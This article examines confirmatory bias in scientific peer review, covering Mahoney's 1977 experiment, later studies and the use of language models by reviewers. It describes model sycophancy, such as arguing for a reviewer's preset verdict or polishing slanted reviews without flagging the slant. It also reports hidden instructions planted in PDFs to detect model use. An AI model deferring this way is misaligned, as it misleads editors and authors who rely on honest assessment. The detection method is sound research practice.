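# Confirmatory bias when language models assist scientific peer review

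## What confirmatory bias is and how language models are used in peer review

Confirmatory bias in peer review is the tendency to judge a study more favorably because its findings match the reviewer's prior view. Psychologists were running experiments on it in the 1970s. Many reviewers now give manuscripts to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude that produces text in answer to a written request. These models tend to agree with their users, so a reviewer who dislikes a finding may get back a fluent, well-organized case against it. The model could instead agree with the author and present the paper's claims confidently to a reviewer who was inclined to dismiss them.

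### How peer review works

Peer review is the scrutiny of a scholar's work by other experts in the same field, normally before publication. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps at a journal. An editor checks that the submission fits the journal and meets its formal standards, then invites reviewers. The reviewers assess the work independently and recommend for or against publication. If the paper looks promising, the editor sends it back for revision, sometimes more than once, and then decides whether to publish it.

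Large computer science conferences follow much the same process, but on a fixed schedule and with numerical scores. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Authors can respond to the reviews in a written rebuttal. An area chair, who does much of an editor's work, then runs a discussion among the reviewers, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends a decision. The size of these conferences explains some of the appeal of automation. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference had 17,886 reviewers.

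### Confirmatory bias and its neighbors

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, defined confirmatory bias as the tendency to give weight and credence to experiences that fit one's views and to overlook or explain away those that don't. For a reviewer, these experiences are other people's findings. Mahoney found that reviewers for a behaviorist journal rated identical methods higher when the results supported behaviorism. Because the bias depends on whether a finding matches the reviewer's beliefs, reviewers from the opposite school should favor the other paper.

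Positive-outcome bias is a preference for studies that found an effect, whatever the reader believed beforehand. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues. In the trial, 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals assessed matched manuscripts, which were versions of one paper that differed only in whether they reported a positive finding or no difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, rated its methods higher, and found fewer errors in it.

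These two biases can occur together. A surgeon who expects a treatment to work has both reasons to like the positive version, and only a study that measures the surgeon's expectations, or recruits people with opposite ones, can separate them. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Mahoney used "positive results" for results that agreed with the reviewers' school of thought. A safer term is "result direction", which means whether the reported finding supports or contradicts the hypothesis in question.

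Prestige bias depends on who wrote a paper rather than on what it found. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same paper but varied which author's name they saw, if any. Of the reviewers who saw only the prominent author's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a little-known author's name.

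### Deference and framing

Deference, usually called sycophancy in the technical literature, is a model's tendency to move its assessment, without new evidence, toward what a person says or seems to want. For example, a model defers if it raises a paper's score after a rebuttal that only repeats that the work is important. Raising the score is a correction if the rebuttal points to a control experiment that the first assessment missed.

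Framing is wording or context that signals how a paper should be judged without changing its methods or data. Calling a modest effect "striking" in an abstract is framing, and so is a reviewer's remark that the paper looks weak. A reviewer's stated view is any opinion of the paper or its hypothesis that the reviewer gives the model before or during the assessment.

Models probably defer to the person asking partly because of how developers train them. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, then goes through a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) explains that people in this stage compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer, and that those preferences shape the finished model. People often like hearing that they are right, and they can't always check whether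 an answer is correct, so they can reward agreement without meaning to. If they prefer answers that agree with the person asking even slightly more often, training pushes the model toward agreeing. That last step is an inference from how the training works; Verma doesn't test whether it produces deference.

Leniency differs from deference, though the two are easy to confuse. Verma's group had six OpenAI models, all since superseded, review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The researchers supplied the conference's own reviewing guidelines and did not indicate which verdict they wanted. Four of the six models accepted nearly every paper, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The models could not have been deferring to a reviewer, because no reviewer had stated a view. If a model raises every score by the same amount, the gap in scores between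 papers a reviewer agrees with and papers the reviewer disagrees with does not change.

### Where a model enters a review, and whose framing it receives

Some uses of AI come before review begins. For its 2027 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave authors a week of access to an automated Google tool that comments on drafts. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) state that only the authors receive the feedback and that it plays no part in the review. Such a tool may change how authors present their paper, but it doesn't assess the paper for anyone involved in the decision.

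A reviewer delegates the most by uploading the manuscript and asking a language model for a whole review. If the reviewer adds nothing else, the model works from the author's framing, including the title, the claims of novelty and the discussion section's interpretation of the results. If the reviewer asks for a review that recommends rejection, the model also receives the reviewer's verdict, and its task becomes finding reasons for it. Some reviewers do seem to use models this way. When Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for or helped run ICML 2026, respondents' examples of inappropriate use included getting a model to justify a recommendation already decided on.

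A reviewer can also type a few bullet points and have the model expand them into paragraphs. The model then works from the reviewer's framing, and if it isn't given the paper, it can't check the points against it. It can only improve the wording, which may make a thin objection look well considered. In the same survey, 22.8% of reviewers whose policy allowed limited AI help said they had used a model this way. The policy permitted polishing and prohibited handing over judgment, but it didn't mention expanding notes.

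Some venues have a model comment on a finished review, as ICLR did in a 2025 trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. The model receives the reviewer's verdict and all the arguments for it. A model that deferred to the reviewer would suggest better wording for a slanted review without pointing out the slant, and that omission would be hard to spot.

A venue can instead commission a separate AI review and label it as such. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did this for 22,977 papers at its AAAI-26 conference, alongside the human reviews. A model used this way can work from the manuscript and the organizers' instructions without a reviewer's opinion, so the main framing in its input is the author's. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts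 on every measure they could construct. However, a review that is thorough and accurate on every point can still be more critical of findings that point in one direction.

The last use is summarizing the reviews for an editor or area chair. The model receives several reviewers' framings at once, perhaps with the author's rebuttal, and any leaning the editor or chair mentions. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, note that early systems for writing meta-reviews first predicted acceptance or rejection, then generated text to fit the prediction. A chair who tells a modern chatbot the decision before asking for the summary sets up the same order.

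### How common these uses are

The most quoted figure for AI-generated reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran detection software sold by the company Pangram on all of them. The software classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and more than half as having some AI involvement. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for what it produced.

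Pangram tested its detection software on ICLR reviews from 2022, which it treated as human-written. The software mistook about 1 in 1,000 for lightly AI-edited text and none for fully AI-generated text. Pangram reported these results itself, and they cover only reviews written without a model. Reviews that a person thought through and a model then rewrote are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently labeled human-written but AI-polished reviews as AI-written. A label of "fully AI-generated" is therefore decent evidence that a model wrote the sentences in a review, but weaker evidence that a model formed the judgment.

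Emi argues that reviewers handed their judgment to the model too, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and suggests sycophancy as a possible cause. General leniency would explain the pattern equally well. The pattern would also appear if reviewers who rely on a model were more generous, or less engaged, to begin with.

ICML 2026 provides better evidence, because Kim and colleagues could compare what reviewers wrote with what they later admitted. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models at all and put others under a permissive policy, which allowed help with understanding papers and polishing text.

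| Measure at ICML 2026 | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported using a model (anonymous survey) | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram's software classed as human-written (sample, by the paper's policy) | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Reviews that a hidden-text check flagged | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |

For the hidden-text check, organizers placed machine-readable instructions in each PDF telling any model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its output, then searched the reviews for those phrases. False alarms were extremely unlikely, but the check could miss model use. It flagged about 3% of reviews under a policy where nine in ten surveyed reviewers said they had used a model. A reviewer who pasted in only notes, or rewrote the output, would have escaped detection. The survey probably underestimates use under the ban, since it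 was voluntary and left out the people whom the conference had caught. The true rate under the ban is therefore uncertain, though it was clearly well above 1.5%.

Among reviewers who used a model, 73.8% had it edit or polish their text and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. Under the permissive policy, 16.2% of reviewers had a model draft an outline or part of the review, which the policy forbade. Area chairs had no specific guidance. Of the 160 who answered, 75 had used a model. Of the 72 who described how they used it, 45.8% had it synthesize the reviews.

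Figures on reviewers' use of AI are scarcer outside machine learning. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI. Their own study examined policies rather than actual use, and found that 28 of 48 leading medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI, compared with 13 of 63 AI conferences. The experiments of Mahoney and of Emerson took place in psychology and orthopedics, so they don't cover machine learning, the field with the best figures on AI use.

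### How bias could get in

ICML also randomized part of its policy assignment, and average scores were almost the same under the ban (3.31) and the permissive policy (3.32). This suggests that the permissive policy didn't make reviewers more generous overall, but it is little evidence about confirmatory bias, which is the gap between scores for papers that match reviewers' beliefs and scores for equally good papers that contradict them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers working alone give 4 to papers that match their beliefs and 3 to papers that contradict them, and that with a model's help they give 4.5 and 2.5. The average of the two scores is still 3.5, but the gap has doubled. The amplification ratio is the gap with the model divided by the gap without it, which is 2 in this example. A ratio above 1 means the model has made the bias stronger, and a ratio below 1 means it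 has made the bias weaker.

The author's framing is one way a model could change that ratio, and it is part of the model's input whenever the model is given the manuscript. It could increase or reduce confirmatory bias, since a model that agrees with a confident author would favor the paper whether or not the reviewer likes the finding. If the reviewer is skeptical, that might offset some of the prejudice.

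The reviewer's stated view is the more direct danger. When a reviewer includes notes, a draft or a preferred verdict in the request, the model can return the reviewer's own belief with supporting arguments, and the reviewer may mistake this for a second opinion. An editor reading the finished review sees only the arguments. A separately commissioned AI review can avoid this problem by keeping reviewers' opinions out of the request.

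Finally, a model may be biased even without any cue from the user. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that models inherit the bias of a scientific literature that mostly reports successes, and may therefore be poor at judging flawed or failed work. Lee says this is untested. If it is right, the direct result would resemble positive-outcome bias. A model that gave lower scores to findings that contradict the prevailing view in its training text would be closer to showing confirmatory bias. Either would be a problem for a committee, because human reviewers' different beliefs partly offset one another, while reviewers who all consult the same model would share its bias. There is some evidence that AI reviewers' judgments are similar. In a simulation on 60 ICLR papers, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*,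 found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

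## The 1977 experiment that reversed a study's results

To test whether reviewers judge a study more harshly because of its findings, Mahoney wrote five versions of a fictitious paper and sent each to a different group of reviewers, who thought they were doing an ordinary review for an editor. Comparing published papers with rejected ones can't answer this question, because papers with different findings usually differ in quality and topic too.

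Mahoney believed this was the first controlled experiment on journal review, but in *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?*, Armstrong (1982) cites experiments on referee bias from 1970 and 1975. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) credits Mahoney more narrowly with the earliest rigorous experimental demonstration that people process evidence in a biased way.

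### One paper in five versions

The reviewers came from the 1974 guest list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted behaviorism, which explains and changes behavior largely through rewards and other consequences, so Mahoney assumed that its reviewers shared this outlook. He randomly assigned 75 of them to the five versions of the paper, 15 to each, and asked them to judge it by the journal's criteria. Sixty-seven replied, leaving 12 to 14 in each group. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, counts the experiment among the best controlled in the field because of its random assignment and 89% response rate.

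The paper dealt with an ongoing dispute over rewarding children for classroom work, a behaviorist practice that schools had adopted. Some psychologists argued that a reward could make a child value an activity less for its own sake, so that interest would fall once the rewards stopped. Nearly all behaviorists denied this and replied that rewards often increase interest.

In the invented study, three groups of preschool children could play with puzzles and books during a two-week baseline. For the next four weeks, one group earned toy prizes for solving more puzzles, an "exposure" group had the same activities without prizes, and a control group had no access to either activity. After a six-week break, all the children could choose freely between the activities for four weeks, with no prizes. This last period mattered most to the dispute because it would show whether the rewarded children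 had lost interest.

A graph showed the results as three curves. In the version that supported behaviorism, curve A stood for the rewarded children and curve C for the exposure group. To make the version that contradicted behaviorism, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of those two curves. The introduction, methods and bibliography stayed the same. One of the journal's associate editors had judged the introduction and methods good enough for the journal.

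Because of the swap, both versions reported an effect of the same size, in opposite directions. The version Mahoney called "negative" reported that rewards did harm, not that they had no effect, so "supportive" and "contrary" are clearer names for the two versions. Cicchetti cites the outcome alongside earlier work on bias against negative findings, which can obscure this distinction. A reviewer who simply preferred effects to null results would have had no reason to favor either version, so the experiment separates confirmatory bias from positive-outcome bias.

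Another group received only the introduction and methods. Mahoney told these reviewers that the rest was still in preparation and that the editor would assess it separately. The supportive and contrary groups saw results but no discussion section, and he gave them the same excuse for the omission.

The remaining two groups received ambiguous results with a discussion. One curve stood higher than another but was falling, so the conclusion depended on whether a reader looked at the level or the trend. In the discussion, one group read an argument that rewards had not undermined interest, and the other read an argument that they had. Mahoney couldn't predict how reviewers would read the curves, so he swapped the labels on about half the copies in each group. Only the interpretation differed between the two groups, so comparing them tested the effect of the author's framing.

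### What the reviewers recommended

Reviewers rated each aspect of the paper as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 and 6. He scored their recommendations on the same scale, as reject (0), accept with major revisions (2), accept with minor revisions (4) or accept (6).

| Average score (0 to 6) | Supportive results | Contrary results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
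| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Every reviewer read the same methods, yet the contrary group rated them 1.8 points lower than the supportive group. The contrary group also gave lower scores for how the paper presented its data (2.6 against 4.3) and for its scientific contribution (2.4 against 4.3). Chance could easily explain the difference between the two average scores for relevance, 4.9 and 5.2, although Armstrong's summary says reviewers thought the contrary paper less relevant.

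Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well, since several reviewers sent useful references for the author, one wrote almost 2,000 words, and another worked out a statistical analysis of the made-up data by hand. The written comments still differed sharply between versions. One reviewer of the supportive version called it "an excellent paper" and found little to criticize, while a reviewer of the contrary version saw so many problems that it was hard to know where to start.

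Across the supportive and contrary groups, reviewers' methodology ratings and final recommendations had a correlation of .94. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a reviewer forms one overall impression and rates every part of the paper to match. The correlation can't show whether the verdict shaped the rating or the rating shaped the verdict. Either way, a complaint about the methods would have looked independent to an editor, even though the reviewer might have accepted the same methods if the curves had been labeled differently.

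Papers with ambiguous results fared worst. The average recommendation was 0.5 when the discussion favored behaviorism and 1.4 when it opposed it, so reviewers mostly leaned toward rejection. The discussion's slant made no statistically significant difference to any rating, and the slightly higher recommendations went to the version that contradicted the reviewers' presumed beliefs. Some reviewers objected that the data couldn't support the author's conclusions, which suggests that they judged the data independently of the author's framing. But this is weak evidence that framing has no effect on reviewers, because the two groups had only 27 people combined and the scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that neither discussion could have lowered them much.

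### Did the reviewers agree with each other?

After the reviews were in, Mahoney revealed the experiment and asked the reviewers to predict how closely their ratings would match their colleagues'. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they predicted .72 for the recommendation, but Mahoney calculated .30. For methodology, they predicted .69 and he calculated .03.

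These low figures don't support Cicchetti's conclusion that the reviewers probably did disagree. Cicchetti reasons that the experiment controlled the differences between manuscripts that confuse ordinary comparisons. But Mahoney's measure, the intraclass correlation, compares how much ratings differ between papers with how much they differ among reviewers of the same paper. Here the "papers" were five versions with identical methods, so even reviewers who thought almost alike would have scored close to zero for methodology. The published coefficients for methodology and the recommendation can be recalculated from Mahoney's tests of the differences between groups.

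The spread of scores within a group is better evidence. Among reviewers of the contrary version, methodology ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on a scale spanning only six points, so people rated the same pages very differently. Even this disagreement may not be a fault. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that specialists with different training notice different features of a paper, so some disagreement among them is to be expected.

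High agreement wouldn't have been reassuring either. Mahoney pointed out that reviewers could agree perfectly by sharing the same prejudice.

### The accidental error

The methods section contained a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It said that the study divided eight children at random into threes, which is impossible. The intended number was 12, and the results table showed data for 12 children, so reviewers who received results had a second sign of the mistake. Though accidental, it served the same purpose as a planted error, a known flaw that lets researchers check what reviewers catch.

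Mahoney reported the percentage of each group that pointed out the problem. The group sizes give the counts.

| Version | Signs of the error | Reviewers who pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive results | 2 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Contrary results | 2 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| No results | 1 | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favoring behaviorism | 2 | 7 of 13 (53.8%) |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against behaviorism | 2 | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |

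The gap between 25% and 71.4% could mean that reviewers checked less carefully when they liked the result, more carefully when they disliked it, or both. An editor would want to know which, because lax reviewing means that the papers reviewers like need extra checking, whereas extra scrutiny means that the papers they dislike are held to a higher standard than others.

The no-results group's rate of 35.7% is much closer to the supportive group's than to the contrary group's, which suggests that reviewers normally missed the error and were extra severe only when the finding was unwelcome. But the no-results group had only one sign of the error to notice, and more of these reviewers might have caught it if they had seen the table. With a higher baseline, reviewers would appear less severe toward the contrary paper and more lenient toward the supportive one.

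The ambiguous versions offer another baseline, because their reviewers saw both supportive and contrary results. Of these 27 reviewers, 11 (41%) pointed out the error, a rate again closer to the supportive group's. But these reviewers weren't neutral, since they gave the lowest recommendations of any group. If dislike alone drove the search for errors, they should have caught this one at least as often as the contrary group did. Among the ambiguous versions, the one whose discussion favored behaviorism drew more reports of the error than the one whose discussion opposed it, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

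The numbers are too small to settle whether the direction of the results affected how often reviewers mentioned the error. If direction made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one between the supportive and contrary groups would be about .047 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If one more reviewer of the supportive version had mentioned the error, that probability would have been about .11. Neither group differs significantly from the no-results group (p is about .68 for the supportive version and .13 for the contrary one).

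Some reviewers may also have noticed the error without reporting it, and Mahoney could count only what appeared in the reviews. A reviewer who planned to recommend acceptance may have taken the wrong number for a typing slip, which it was, while one who planned to recommend rejection had more reason to mention it.

Other research makes it plausible that reviewers judge unwelcome results more severely. MacCoun describes an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which students took a test for a fictitious enzyme. Those who got the unwelcome result were more than twice as likely to test themselves again. In a study by Edwards and Smith, people examined evidence more extensively when it went against their beliefs. Neither study involved journal reviewers, but in the trial that EASE summarized, orthopedic reviewers also found more errors in the less welcome version of a paper.

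The reviewers who apparently disliked the result caught the error most often, and the error was real, so their strictness wasn't wrong in itself. The process was unfair because the supportive paper got an easier reading. A model that checked every manuscript for impossible numbers, whatever the finding, would therefore help most with the papers that reviewers were inclined to like.

### How far the inference holds

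The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap of 1.8 points in methodology ratings is compatible with a true difference from just above zero to about 3.5 points. (The confidence intervals printed in Mahoney's paper are wrong because they are centered on the test statistics instead of the differences between groups.) An overall test across all five groups found no significant difference in methodology ratings, so the evidence for the gap comes from the planned comparison between the supportive and contrary versions.

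Mahoney also tested five scores, counting the recommendation. The supportive and contrary groups differed significantly on four of them, but none of those differences would pass the 1% threshold that a simple correction for five comparisons requires. That correction is harsh when ratings are as closely correlated as these were, but the correlation also means that the four significant differences shouldn't count as four separate confirmations.

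A more basic weakness is that Mahoney never measured what the reviewers believed. Guest reviewing for a behaviorist journal is a reasonable sign of sympathy with behaviorism, but weak evidence of a particular person's view of rewards. One reviewer in the no-results group wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, the outcome behaviorists were supposed to resist. If other reviewers thought the same way, the averages probably understate the bias among committed behaviorists. This fits MacCoun's review, which reports that later researchers reliably found such bias in people with extreme attitudes but had trouble reproducing it in moderates.

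The experiment also lacked reviewers from the opposing school. The contrary curves may have looked less plausible to any psychologist, whatever their views on rewards, which would have produced the same scores. Recruiting psychologists who believed that rewards undermine interest would have tested this. Two years later, Lord and colleagues used such a design with students who supported or opposed capital punishment. MacCoun recounts that each side gave better ratings to whichever study agreed with it, even when the researchers swapped the two studies' methods.

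The results came from one topic, one journal's reviewers and one invented paper. The missing sections also made the task odd, and several reviewers complained about judging an incomplete manuscript. The deception seems to have worked, since only four of the 57 reviewers who answered the follow-up questionnaire had been somewhat suspicious. Thirteen reacted badly, mainly because Mahoney had deceived them. Armstrong reports that Mahoney later said the experiment led to attempts to have him fired.

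These limits are common in the field. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Bias in peer review*, argue that weaknesses in the research make it unclear whether many supposed biases exist and how large they are. Mahoney's experiment provides stronger evidence about cause than most. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the contrary version happened to reach harsher reviewers, and the identical methods rule out a real difference in how the study was done. The direction of the result therefore probably changed how these reviewers judged the paper, and confirmatory bias is the most natural explanation. The numbers are much less useful for estimating how strongly reviewers in other fields, or reviewers today, would respond to an unwelcome finding.

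## How large the bias is in later experiments, and when doubt is reasonable

Mahoney's experiment left open whether reviewers with the opposite beliefs would have preferred the paper with the opposite results. Later researchers tested this by recruiting people from both sides of a dispute, or by measuring people's beliefs before showing them a study, and they generally found confirmatory bias. Other well-known experiments changed only whether the study found an effect, so they mainly show positive-outcome bias.

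### When a study agrees or disagrees with a belief

Koehler published two experiments in 1993. The first involved 297 graduate students. As MacCoun describes it, Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed the students studies with good or poor evidence. They rated a study more favorably when it agreed with the belief they had just acquired, and the difference was larger when the belief was strong. Nobody's career or reputation depended on a fictitious issue, so the bias doesn't seem to require that kind of personal stake.

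The second experiment used convictions that people already held. In *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, the blogger ersby (2013) recounts that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics and asked each to evaluate a report of an invented telepathy experiment with a sender and a receiver. Koehler varied whether the results were positive or negative. He also varied the experiment's quality by changing such things as the method of randomization and whether the judges were blind. People answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments.

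Both camps gave better ratings to reports that agreed with them. This is strong evidence of confirmatory bias, because a general liking for positive findings would have led both camps to favor the same reports. MacCoun notes that the effect was stronger among the skeptics, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The samples were also small. With reply rates of 38% and 30%, about 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics took part, or around ten skeptics for each version of the report.

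Most of the written comments were negative, and the good studies didn't get significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. An editor would therefore have learned little about a study's quality from the amount of criticism it received.

Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants what they thought a study would find before they read it. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methodology more positively and its results as more important and interesting. They also rated the results as more obvious, which might count against a paper in a real review.

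Reviewers' politics can have a similar effect. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues in which psychologists reviewed one of two matched manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when it reported that the activists had better well-being than other students. More recently, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a fictitious study of relations between a majority and a minority. The researchers rated the same research design higher when the conclusion had left-liberal implications. That fits confirmatory bias if most of them leaned left, but comparing the two versions can't show what any of them believed.

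### When only the topic changes

Resch, Ernst and Garrow kept the result the same and varied the treatment. They randomly assigned 398 reviewers to one of two versions of a short, invented report on a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. One version tested hydroxycitrate, which they presented as an orthodox drug, and the other tested homeopathic sulphur. Watts explains in *Times Higher Education* that Garrow edited a nutrition journal and sent the report out on its headed paper, so the reviewers thought it was a real submission.

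Reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for importance, but none of their scores for eight separate elements of the paper, including its methodology and reliability, differed significantly between the versions. Garrow was surprised that the overall difference was so small, and thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of acceptance at an orthodox journal.

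Reviewers who thought homeopathy implausible had reason to doubt the finding, but the lowest rating on the importance scale was "trivial even if true". If a homeopathic remedy did suppress appetite, that would be a more important discovery than another conventional drug. The lower rating therefore looks more like dislike of the topic than reasoned doubt. It probably reflects the reviewers' beliefs, but the comparison doesn't include anyone known to favor homeopathy, who might have rated the homeopathy paper higher.

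*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* has the same weakness in its main comparison but partly makes up for it. One hundred people with a background in psychology read one of two virtually identical abstracts, 50 for each, which presented the findings as either parapsychology or neuroscience. Participants rated the neuroscience version as stronger, more valid and more reliable, but that alone could be prejudice against a field. They also completed a questionnaire about their beliefs and experiences related to parapsychology, and those who scored higher gave the parapsychology abstract better ratings. This correlation points to confirmatory bias, though other differences between believers and skeptics might help to explain it.

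In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) also used a disputed subject, astrology, and reported further evidence of confirmation bias in psychology. Abstracts leave out most of what a reviewer would normally check, so people judging them may rely more on whether the conclusion sounds right.

### When only the outcome changes

Emerson and colleagues' orthopedic trial, with 210 reviewers, was the most realistic test of how a study's outcome alone affects reviewers. The invented study compared two ways of preventing infection after surgery: one dose of antibiotics beforehand, or the same dose plus another 24 hours of treatment afterward. One approach did better in the positive version, and neither did better in the other version. *Journal bias*, in Science News, reports that the researchers put the same five subtle errors into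 both versions. They had also warned people on the journals' reviewer lists that they might receive a test manuscript sometime that year.

| Measure | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Recommended publication, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| Recommended publication, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
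| Average number of planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The gap in recommendations was 27 percentage points at one journal and 7 at the other, where it wasn't statistically significant. The apparent size of the bias depended heavily on which journal the reviewers came from, even with the same manuscript.

Reviewers found about twice as many errors in the no-difference version, but they still missed more than four out of five. For an editor, the low detection rate is a bigger problem than the gap. Reviewers may also miss more errors in a paper that impresses them for reasons unrelated to its results. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version stronger and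 missed its errors more often.

Emerson's trial is good evidence of positive-outcome bias but weak evidence of confirmatory bias. The researchers chose a question surgeons were still debating, so that either answer would matter to patients. Some reviewers presumably expected the longer treatment to help, which may have widened the gap between the versions. Comparing the versions can't separate these reviewers from those who simply prefer a clear finding.

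An experiment at a 2015 psychology conference found a smaller effect. The organizers, Elson, Huff and Utz, added an invented abstract to the real submissions. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* explains that each of 127 reviewers saw a version with either a statistically significant or a nonsignificant result, presented as either an original study or a replication. Versions with a significant result scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039). Whether the study was presented as a replication made no difference. Elson and colleagues thought the effect was too small to have changed acceptance rates much at that conference.

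The abstract was only 300 words, which could have exaggerated the influence of the result. On the other hand, these reviewers may have been unusually alert to the problem. The organizers had invited Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about publication bias, to give the keynote.

Evidence from real submissions is similar but less certain. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed submitted manuscripts and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative results. After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That range includes both a slight preference for negative results and nearly double the odds for positive ones. These findings don't contradict Emerson, but without random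 assignment they can't confirm that the outcome itself affected publication.

### Null results that experts did or didn't expect

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) came closer to combining outcome with expectation. In it, 480 economists each read four short descriptions of hypothetical studies. Half the descriptions gave a large effect and half an effect close to zero, called a null result. In a study of an $8,000 grant for students from low-income households, the share completing a degree rose by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, was 2.9 points in both cases.

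The economists thought a study was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published if it had a null result. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower, although the design was the same. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did, so inexperience doesn't explain the penalty. The main reservation is about who took part, since only 3.4% of the 14,087 people invited completed the survey.

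Some descriptions included a forecast by experts in the field. The penalty for a null result grew by 6.3 percentage points when the experts had forecast a large effect, and stayed the same when they had forecast an effect near zero. The increase looks like confirmatory bias, but that bias should also have reduced the penalty when the forecast matched the null result. The forecasts were also other people's expectations, which the economists may not have shared. And the extra penalty applied to the estimated chance of publication, which is a prediction about how journals behave.

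Chopra and colleagues found no significant extra penalty in the economists' own quality ratings when a null result went against the forecast. The confidence interval runs from 41% of a standard deviation lower to 24% higher, which is too wide to rule out an extra penalty. The experiment is clear evidence of positive-outcome bias. It also suggests that economists expect journals to penalize unexpected null results, but it does not show whether economists would do so themselves.

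The economists predicted that an unexpected null result would do worse than an expected one, which is the opposite of what should happen if journals favored findings that surprise the field. Journals can have a good reason to favor such findings. Chopra and colleagues cite work by Frankel and Kasy showing that a journal should do so if it wants to influence policy as much as possible.

In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers mistakenly judged null results to be much less precise than significant ones, by 1.27 standard deviations, even though the standard errors were the same. A null result can be inconclusive, since an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9 leaves room for a true effect of almost 7. But the significant estimate of 6.6 has the same standard error, so the true effect there could be below 1.

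### Separating the two preferences

*Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023) measured positive-outcome bias and confirmatory bias in the same experiment. Participants compared experiments and rated their belief in the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to 2. People who thought the hypothesis equally likely to be true or false still showed positive-outcome bias, preferring an experiment with positive results by 0.37 on the study's preference measure. That preference grew by 0.29 for each step toward believing the hypothesis, which is confirmatory bias.

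According to these figures, the strongest believers would favor positive results by 0.95, while the strongest disbelievers would favor negative ones by 0.21, because the two preferences add together among believers and largely cancel out among disbelievers. A large sample added 0.34 and random assignment 0.25, so for a neutral participant a positive result counted about as much as a large sample. The calculation assumes that the effect of belief is linear, and the participants were comparing experiments, not writing reviews.

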